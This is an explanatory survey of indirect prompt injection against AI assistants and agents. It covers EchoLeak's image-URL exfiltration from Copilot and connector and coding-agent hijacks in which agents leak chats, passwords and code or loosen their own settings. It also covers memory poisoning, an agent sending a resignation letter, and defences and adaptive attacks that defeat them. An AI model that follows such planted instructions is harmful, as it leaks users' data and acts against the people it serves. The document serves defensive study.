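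An outsider could carry out the attack just by emailing an employee. The message contained ordinary text and no malware. Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Aim's own account, explains that the instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. This wording was enough to get the message past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions.

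The employee had to use Copilot, but didn't need to open the email or click on anything. When the employee asked a question about work, Copilot searched the mailbox and other company sources, and could retrieve the attacker's email along with confidential material. The email covered several common office topics so that Copilot was more likely to retrieve it. Copilot then followed the planted instruction and put sensitive information into the address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

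EchoLeak is usually called a "zero-click" attack, which means that the victim never has to click on the attacker's material but still has to use Copilot in the normal way. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning email in the background, but Ravia describes an attack that begins when the user asks Copilot something, as do Reddy and Gujral.

Microsoft had tried to prevent this by letting Copilot load images only from a list of trusted addresses, much as it seems to have done for Bing Chat in 2023. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses, so the attacker could use it as a relay. Copilot also removed outside links from its replies, but it missed links written in some formats.

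An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, which might have included earlier chat messages, emails, Teams messages and company files, depending on the conversation. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it.

Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found further problems in May, and finished the repair that month on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair, and that it took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

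Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Aim knew of no victims. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the evidence would mostly be in the records of Microsoft and its customers. But earlier attacks seem less likely because the flaw was hard to find and Aim kept it private until it was fixed.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which attackers could use prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. They overlook the many earlier cases on Willison's list, as well as Rehberger's 2023 attack on ChatGPT's plugins, which stole an email. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to the attacker's material or severely limited what could leak, while EchoLeak needed only a delivered email and an ordinary question.

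EchoLeak also fits part of the argument about better instruction-following. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Ravia considers the model's ability to follow complex, loosely written instructions crucial to the attack. A weaker model might have failed to pick out the sensitive information or to write the address correctly.

### Connectors and the limits of approval

A connector gives an assistant tools from an outside service, along with descriptions of when and how to use them. The model reads these descriptions, so whoever writes them can plant instructions there.

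*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated that April. The company connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a WhatsApp account and to a rogue connector. At first the connector offered only a harmless tool that supplied a fact of the day. After the user approved it, the connector replaced the tool's description with instructions on how to send WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp.

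WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the attack, because the agent could read the messages just as the user could. Isolating the rogue connector's code would not have prevented it either, because the agent only had to read the description of the connector's tool, not run it.

Two days after publishing this demonstration, Invariant Labs added another that required no rogue connector. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This attack was harder to carry out, and the researchers had to adapt the planted text to the place where it would appear. They suggest that training on the instruction hierarchy may have made the model less likely to follow instructions in a tool's results than in its description, but they did not test this explanation.

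Cursor did ask the user to approve each outgoing message, the kind of check the Rule of Two relies on. But the approval box seemed to show only a brief greeting. The stolen data was further along the line, visible only if the user scrolled sideways, and the recipient appeared as a phone number that few people would recognise. A careful user could easily have approved it. Approval works only if the product clearly shows people what they are approving.

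### Coding agents and the software supply chain

Programmers rely on packages, examples and instructions written by strangers, which security engineers call the software supply chain. An attacker who tampers with it usually has to get someone to run malicious code, but with a coding agent, tampering with the documentation can be enough.

Willison's page *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated against Antigravity, Google's coding product. PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that explained how to connect two pieces of software. After reading the page, Antigravity's agent collected passwords and code from the programmer's workspace and used its browser to send them to a malicious site. If a stolen password lets the attacker publish software, the damage could spread to everyone who installs it.

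A coding agent is an especially valuable target because it can run commands. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (August 2025) discussed a series of attacks that Rehberger had demonstrated. In several, the agent could edit files without asking, and planted text made it change its own settings to allow more dangerous tools.

Rehberger uses the term "AI Kill Chain" for the general pattern in which a prompt injection takes over an agent that has the user's authority, and the agent then uses its tools automatically. Asking the user before every action breaks the chain at the last step but slows down the agent's work. According to Willison's page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several subscription plans, a sign of great confidence in the feature.

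### Browser agents

A browser agent works inside the user's logged-in accounts, so it rarely needs a password. It also reads whatever page is open, which exposes it to text from almost anyone.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, had a vulnerability that let any malicious website send prompts to the assistant without a click from the user. Anthropic patched it in 2026. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that the security company Koi found the flaw, and that an attacker could have used it to read Google Drive files and steal Gmail access tokens. The flaw put the extension's more than three million users at risk.

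*Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes how researchers demonstrated attacks on seven popular AI browsers and tricked the agents in four of them into handing over personal data.

Attacks on agents can be hard to classify, as a later flaw in Claude for Chrome shows. In May 2026 Manifold Security told Anthropic that another browser extension could forge a click and start one of nine built-in tasks. Three of these tasks made Claude read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document. The Hacker News (2026) examined the version released on 7 July and confirmed the flaw was still there.

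Researchers demonstrated this flaw, which Anthropic had not patched by 14 July. The attack worked only if the user had installed a rogue extension, and by default the user still had to approve the task. Manifold therefore rated the severity 7.7 out of 10, but 9.6 for users who had turned on a mode called "Act without asking".

Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker didn't write any instructions. The forged click only started one of nine tasks whose prompts Anthropic had written. Anthropic had limited outside programs to these tasks in response to an earlier flaw. Manifold proposed fixing the new flaw with one line of code that rejects clicks made by a program, but no comparable line could make a model ignore every planted instruction.

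### Four disclosures in July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped Manifold's finding with three others from roughly the same ten days and attributed all four to one flaw. Each concerns an agent that trusts something it shouldn't, but only one was a planted instruction in the strict sense. The others were the forged click, a poisoned model, and a count of how often connectors change.

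Some personal agents keep notes about the user between conversations. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could add a false note by planting an instruction in a single email, without seeing how the agent reacted. The attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the note without the user noticing and behaved differently because of it in a later session.

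The researchers' demonstration succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases against the personal agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4. Against an agent built with Anthropic's software and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 71.4%. The tests used a real email system but assumed that users don't inspect the agent's saved notes or intermediate steps. A user who did might catch the false note.

Zhang and colleagues showed persistence in software that people could already run, whereas Greshake and colleagues had shown it only in a mock application in 2023. Memory also creates a problem for the Rule of Two, which applies to a single session. An agent might read a stranger's email in a session where it can't send anything, save a false note, and trust that note in a later session where it can send messages. To keep the rule's protection, a developer would have to treat the note as untrustworthy, like the email.

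For its survey *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors such changes, tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them (37%) had changed. The survey involved no attack, and most changes were probably ordinary product updates. Slack's connector, for example, went from 14 tools to 32.

Even a legitimate update can make an earlier security review out of date. Twenty-one connectors that could only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it. Suppose a company had approved one of them under the Rule of Two because the agent handled private data and untrusted text but couldn't change anything. After the update, the agent would have all three properties without any new decision by the company. PromptArmor also found that 283 connectors had begun adding their own instructions to the model's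 context, which gives a malicious or hacked connector another place to plant text.

### Companies that used the technique on customers

Some businesses were already trying to influence assistants' memories before these tests. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described "AI Recommendation Poisoning", in which an outsider puts instructions or supposed facts into an assistant's memory and the assistant treats them as the user's own preferences. One way to do this is to get the user to click a malicious link.

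These attacks were real, and companies carried them out rather than typical criminals. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI services in email traffic and found more than 50 examples of these attacks from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies had a similar aim to the seller in Wang and colleagues' study.

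The count shows that real businesses attempted the attack, but not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instructions, or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. Even a victim might not notice that the advice was worse, because they would have no other advice to compare it with.

### Why planted instructions get patches and jailbreaks get policies

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws. DAN and the other jailbreaks of 2023 were at least as famous, but companies mostly treated them as attempts to break their usage rules rather than as security flaws.

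A planted instruction crosses a boundary that security teams already protect. EchoLeak could have let an outsider without an account read files that only employees were allowed to see. SC Media reports that Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection", a name modelled on those of older software vulnerabilities. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot, by contrast, already has permission to use it and is asking for a forbidden answer. The company can respond by retraining the model, updating a filter or suspending the account, but an outsider who only sent an email has no account to suspend.

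An agent may have permission to take an action but be taking it for the wrong person. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to check whom an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't by itself show which actions someone has authorised.

Another reason is that engineers can often find a specific part of the product to fix. In Copilot, they could improve link removal and stop the Teams service from acting as a relay. The fix left the model's basic weakness in place. The record published by GCVE, a vulnerability database, names Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product but gives no version number. Traditional entries usually list the versions users need to replace, but Microsoft could change Copilot for everyone at once.

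Companies didn't always handle jailbreaks and injection flaws differently. Anthropic paid people who found universal jailbreaks, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Injection flaws didn't always get a CVE identifier or a timely fix. OpenAI initially classed ChatGPT's image leak as "won't fix", and The Hacker News found no CVE entry for either of the flaws Manifold had reported.

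These habits affect comparisons of the two attacks based on counts of disclosed vulnerabilities. If a hundred people discover ways to jailbreak a chatbot and one person discovers an injection flaw in an email assistant, the CVE list may gain only the injection flaw. A rise in such entries is good evidence that researchers are finding more flaws in products with tools, but it does little to show that planted instructions have become more common than jailbreaks, because most jailbreaks would never have appeared on the list.

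## 2024 to 2025: defences against planted instructions, and attackers who adapt

Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak closed one route for data to leave Copilot. Other researchers were trying to correct the underlying weakness, a model's tendency to follow instructions in text it should only read. By 2025 they had published many defences that seemed to cut the attack success rate almost to zero.

Most of those figures came from attacks written before the defence existed, or from general-purpose methods that took no account of it. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences with adaptive attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

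### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defences leave the model alone and change the text it reads. Microsoft researchers developed "spotlighting", which alters untrusted text before it enters the context. A note in the system prompt describes the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compared three versions:

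- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- Encoding converts the text into a standard code that the model has to decode as it reads.

They tested these defences on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the planted instruction more than half the time when summarising the documents. A warning in the system prompt barely helped. Adding delimiters roughly halved the attack's success rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero.

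Wei and colleagues had found that encoded requests could get past a model's refusal training. Encoding as a defence uses the same property to keep untrusted text from looking like a command. The model has to decode the text well, which GPT-4 mostly did, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded. Datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four standard language tests, though it doesn't suit some material, such as program code.

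All three versions depend on the model following the note about the marks, which is itself just more text. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned the system prompt could insert matching delimiters, and they recommended against delimiting partly for that reason.

In the retest by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. They describe a version that uses delimiters, the weakest of the three spotlighting methods, so this result doesn't show how well datamarking or encoding would have done. Google DeepMind tested a version with marks throughout the text on Gemini 2.0. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gave only marginal protection, even against non-adaptive attacks.

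### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that looks for planted instructions and blocks what it finds. Developers usually build one by training a small language model on harmless text and known attacks. A detector is easy to add to an existing product because the main model stays the same.

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The automated attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score, which many real attackers couldn't. But competition participants also beat the detectors hundreds of times.

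Many of the successful texts read like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of real notices. Detectors that flag improbable strings of words also fail, because fluent English isn't improbable. Shi and colleagues tested one set to flag 1% of harmless text, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Giving the detector the user's request as well should help. One of Google's detectors compares the request with the model's response, without access to the retrieved text, and flags a response that the request doesn't explain. This detector and the others Google tested had middling results.

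A defence called MELON gets the same information by running the agent twice. In the second run, a harmless request to summarise the retrieved text replaces the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the retrieved text probably caused it. Adaptive attacks beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they stop crude attacks cheaply.

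### Training a model to separate instructions from data

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) proposed a two-part defence meant to separate instructions from data in language models, much as databases are protected from SQL injection.

1. Ordinary software takes the instruction and the data as separate inputs. It joins them with reserved markers, and deletes any imitation of those markers from the data.
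2. Developers train the model on normal examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data. The correct answer to these ignores the extra instruction.

The software enforces the separation exactly, but the model doesn't always follow it. With StruQ, every hand-written attack in the researchers' tests succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often. The search method that Zou and colleagues invented for jailbreaks succeeded 97% of the time against an undefended Llama model and 58% against the defended one.

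*StruQ* shows the model only the right answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added the wrong one. For an input x that contains a planted instruction, let y⁺ be the answer to the user's task and y⁻ the answer to the planted one. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from the original model, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model makes y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely than they were at the start. In the researchers' own tests, SecAlign held most automated attacks below 10%, less than a quarter of the rate against StruQ.

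Those tests were narrow. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the published rates for both defences came mainly from a single planted instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues report that adaptive attackers with full access to the model succeeded up to 70% of the time against the two defences.

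When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to larger models in *Meta-SecAlign*, they found that it also made agents less useful. The training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent is often the user's request.

After training with planted instructions only at the end, one Llama model solved 15.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, down from 59.8%. The attack success rate was 0%, but an agent that ignores its user is bound to be hard to hijack. A low attack success rate therefore means little without a measure of how much useful work the agent still does.

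Meta SecAlign, the improved version, puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data and uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples. The trained model solved 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and the fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% before training. Its developers called it an initial step, not a solution, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it 96% of the time.

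### Google's layers

Large companies combine several defences. In June 2025 Google described the layers that protect Gemini when it works with a user's email and documents. Detectors remove content that seems to contain malicious instructions. The system surrounds retrieved text with reminders to stick to the user's task. Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, which blocks the route EchoLeak used, and it removes suspicious links from its answers. It asks the user before some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, and notifies the user when a defence has stopped something. Google also trained the model itself to resist planted instructions.

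Shi and colleagues measured how well that training worked. In their main tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event. Text planted there is meant to make the model send the attacker private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker has to find one text that works across conversations they haven't seen. Finding a very successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

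To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated thousands of successful attacks and paired each with a safe response. To get the safe responses, they added a warning to the context and discarded any response that still followed the attack. The training included email attacks but not calendar attacks. The table gives success rates for three automated ways of finding attacks that target the passport number.

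| Scenario | Gemini 2.0, best method | Gemini 2.5, best method | Gemini 2.0, average of three | Gemini 2.5, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 99.8% | 53.6% | 80.3% | 32.9% |
| Calendar | 100% | 94.6% | 98.5% | 51.4% |

Training helped even with a tool it hadn't covered, and didn't noticeably reduce Gemini's general performance. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, and in the calendar scenario that method worked nearly as well after training as before.

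On a fixed test of 1,799 prompts with attacks that the researchers had developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They write that without adaptive attacks they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 is.

The results also give some support to layering. In the calendar scenario, adding a warning after the retrieved text cut the success rate of the best attack on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which lacked the special training, so most of the protection came from a warning of a sentence or two. But the warning told the model not to reveal any private information, and users sometimes want an assistant to share it. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning suits their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call.

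### What a fixed test misses

A fixed test reports the average success rate of a set list of attacks against a defence. An adaptive attacker looks for the attack most likely to succeed, and can try attacks that aren't on the list. If 99 of the 100 attacks in a test always fail and one always works, the test reports a 1% success rate, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time.

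The gap widens if developers train a defence on the same kinds of attack they later test it on. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Adaptive attacks also worked against the two jailbreak defences among the 12 in the retest. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model.

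People were better attackers than software. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together found a successful attack every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. A task counted as broken if any one participant succeeded.

The high success rates don't mean that a typical attacker would break these defences easily. The researchers gave the automated attacks plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could fail, not how much work it would take. The UK AI Security Institute had measured that work for jailbreaks, in hours of expert time. The retest has no such figure for planted instructions, so we can't tell from it whether those attacks had also become slower to develop. The researchers included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so those companies knew about the problem.

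### Direct and indirect attacks in one competition

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two attacks is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

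Participants could attack directly, by chatting with the agent, or indirectly, by planting instructions in data it would read. The table shows how often each approach succeeded.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| A harmful objective, against the agent's rules | 7.0% | no figure |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
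| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones overall. The two totals don't cover the same goals, because one category has no indirect figure, but the gap also appears in every category that has both figures. It is largest for actions, where indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often, and smallest for forbidden content, the traditional aim of a jailbreak.

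These rates are shares of user sessions. Only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded. If the overall session rate of 12.7% gives every session equal weight, indirect attacks made up about a third of the competition's sessions but about 70% of the successful ones.

This is good evidence that agents in early 2025 resisted attacks by their users better than attacks in planted text. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because many of the direct attacks were prompt injections that tried to override a developer's rule, such as one against showing a patient somebody else's medical records. The tasks also differed, and some may have been easier. The organisers provided the route for the planted text, whereas a real attacker has to get it in front of an agent.

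Every model broke its rules for every kind of behaviour at least once. The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single try worked for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and on most models ten tries were enough for nearly all of them. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others too.

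Capability made little consistent difference to robustness, so developers can't count on more capable models to solve the problem. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and better on standard tests, but not proportionally more robust. The models o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed a lot in how well they resisted attacks. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Shi and colleagues saw something similar in successive versions of Gemini, where better instruction-following sometimes made a model easier to attack.

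### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

If no training or filter reliably stops planted instructions, a developer can limit the damage an instruction does when it gets through. The Rule of Two does this by restricting an agent's permissions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, go further and propose changing how the agent works. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm.

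They describe six designs. One removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its reply, which protects against attacks by the user rather than by third parties. It might have helped the Chevrolet dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1. The other five are more relevant to planted instructions.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
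| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
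| Two models | One model plans and uses tools. Another, without tools, reads untrusted text and returns results that the planner can pass on but not read | Corrupt those results |
| Code, then execute | A model writes a complete program for the task, which then runs on the untrusted text | Corrupt the data that the program handles |

The best-known example of the last design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send today's schedule to her manager.

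1. A model turns the request into a short program before any calendar text reaches it. The program reads today's calendar, formats the entries and emails them to the manager.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. For the formatting, the program calls another model, which reads the calendar entries but has no tools.
4. The software puts the formatted text into an email and sends it to the address already in the program.

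A stranger could send a calendar invitation with an instruction to forward the sales figures. The formatting model might follow it, but the model can't open the mailbox, and no step in the program does. The stranger could still change the schedule that the manager receives. The protection against extra actions doesn't depend on how well the planted text is written, so adapting the text helps an attacker much less than it would against a detector.

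This defence makes an agent less flexible, because the model has to know enough about the task to write the program before the system reads any untrusted text. That works for sending a schedule, but not for reading a customer's email and doing whatever it asks, because the next step depends on the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit because they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They ask instead what useful work a restricted agent can do. Companies that sell an assistant for any task will find this limit hard to accept.

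### Whether anyone can solve the problem

In December 2025 a British government agency and a leading developer both said that a complete solution to prompt injection might never come. David C, a technical director at the agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, argued on 8 December in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that marks, detectors and training all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't have. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever deal with prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers dealt with SQL injection.

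He describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to plan for that. When a model reads text from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the sales figures. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and suggests that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not want to use a language model for the job.

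Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared the problem to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with a built-in agent. The company was still optimistic about reducing the risk, because it had trained a model to attack the agent and learn from each failure. In one example, the attacking model placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks and released the improved version to all Atlas users.

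Defenders can adapt too, which is a reason for optimism. OpenAI's attacker has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and a lot of computing power, so the company may find many attacks first. Google works in a similar cycle. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, agrees that the problem isn't one you "solve" and move on from, but explains that Google can block some new attacks by changing a setting, without waiting to retrain a model. Neither company published success rates with these accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much the cycle has achieved.

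Logging failed tool calls may also give defenders some warning. David C recommends it because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. It would help against an attacker who experiments on the victim's assistant, but not one who first practises on their own account with the same product.

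## 2025 to 2026: how common planted instructions are in practice

Benchmarks and competitions can't show how often an assistant would encounter planted instructions in ordinary use, because the researchers who run them supply the planted text or invite others to write it. In 2026 several groups searched the public web for planted instructions. They found them on a tiny share of pages, and the sites' own operators had put most of them there. Criminals are clearly interested, but there is little public evidence that they have stolen much this way.

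### A search of 1.2 billion pages

The most detailed count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). It covers about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half held 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They took phrases from earlier studies and published attacks, then added variants by swapping in synonyms. Many of the 27,860 matches were harmless, because a tutorial about prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack.

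The researchers then checked the matches, partly by hand. They grouped matches with the same wording and position on the page, inspected examples, and kept the ones that worked as an instruction to a machine. But they accepted every match in HTTP headers, which are lines that a server sends before the page and that browsers don't display.

After these checks, 12,075 planted instructions remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about eight pages in every million and one host in 87,000. These counts are lower bounds, since the search would have missed disguised instructions, instructions in other languages and text inside images. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen disguised instructions in its own data but does not estimate how common they are.

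| Who placed the instruction | Instructions | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone publishing on the site, for example a job advert | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

Instructions planted by a site's operator still count as indirect prompt injection, because the operator is a third party to the person whose assistant reads the page. Greshake warned in 2023 that a comment on somebody else's page could be enough for an attack, but only 220 of the 12,075 instructions arrived that way.

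Counting hosts gives a better idea of how many people plant instructions, because an operator can add the same line to every page of a site. Khodayari and colleagues found more examples through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. They searched both directly for the phrases, so these additional examples don't help estimate how common the practice is. About half of the 2,042 hosts used the same template, which tells a model to repeat a fixed text indefinitely. Those instructions seem more likely to have come from one operator or one piece of software than from a thousand people acting separately.

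The practice wasn't new in October 2025. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages and found a planted instruction in 66% of the copies from a year earlier and 93% of those from three months earlier. The difference isn't evidence of growth, because the sample contains only pages that had an instruction in October 2025 and leaves out any page whose owner had removed one by then.

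### Mostly aimed at scrapers

The table shows what the 15,387 instructions were for. One instruction can have several aims.

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keep personal information or copyrighted work away from AI | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
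| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had instructions of both kinds. Much of the disruption is therefore probably the work of website owners who want to spoil the data that AI companies' scrapers collect.

Attempts to expose bots are also mostly defensive. A typical one tells any AI filling in a form to include a telltale phrase, so that the owner can spot automated applications. Instructions that promote something are closer to the seller in Wang and colleagues' study, and 48 of them were meant to get a job candidate past an AI screening system.

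Only 13 cases involved attempted theft, nine of the system prompt and four of secrets such as access keys. Another 157 instructions contained computer commands, some of which would delete files or database tables if an agent ran them.

About 43% of the instructions used jailbreak-style language, which claims to lift the model's restrictions. A count of jailbreaks based on wording could easily include these, although no user had typed them. Nearly all the instructions (99%) told the model to abandon its current task, but this figure is less informative than it seems because the researchers had searched for such phrases and would have missed subtler attempts to influence a model.

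### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions, each worded differently, to see whether they worked. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained the instructions and gave each model every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers checked every reply by hand.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
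| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

On plain text, small models followed the planted instructions 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. The researchers think a page's structure protects a model by showing that a piece of text is a comment or is hidden from human readers. Converting the page to plain text removes that clue.

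Many runs on the longer forms failed because the page didn't fit into the model's context, which partly explains the low rates there. But leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so failures probably explain little of the difference. A more serious problem is that text planted in a header reaches the model only in the raw response, so some of the other runs may not have contained the planted text. This would make the models look safer than they were.

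In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. The models had no tools, so the test measured only whether planted text changed a summary. An agent with access to a mailbox might resist planted instructions better or worse.

An assistant that read a million pages chosen at random from the archive, as plain text, would encounter about eight with a planted instruction. If it obeyed 3.9% of such instructions, it would probably obey none of the eight (8 × 0.039 ≈ 0.3). Real browsing isn't random, though. Planted instructions were more common on job, shopping and web-hosting sites, including some popular ones, and less common on banking sites. An attacker can also design a page to appear in the results of a particular search.

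### Google's scan

Google published a scan of the same archive in April 2026. It also began by searching for well-known phrases. Gemini then classified the purpose of each passage and judged whether the passage looked out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. Because the model has to read the planted text, an instruction could in principle affect its own classification.

Most of the planted instructions Google found were pranks, guidance on how to summarise a page, self-promotion or attempts to deter AI agents. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google used the label "malicious" only for theft and destruction. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes planted instructions for an assistant to collect passwords and email them to the attacker.

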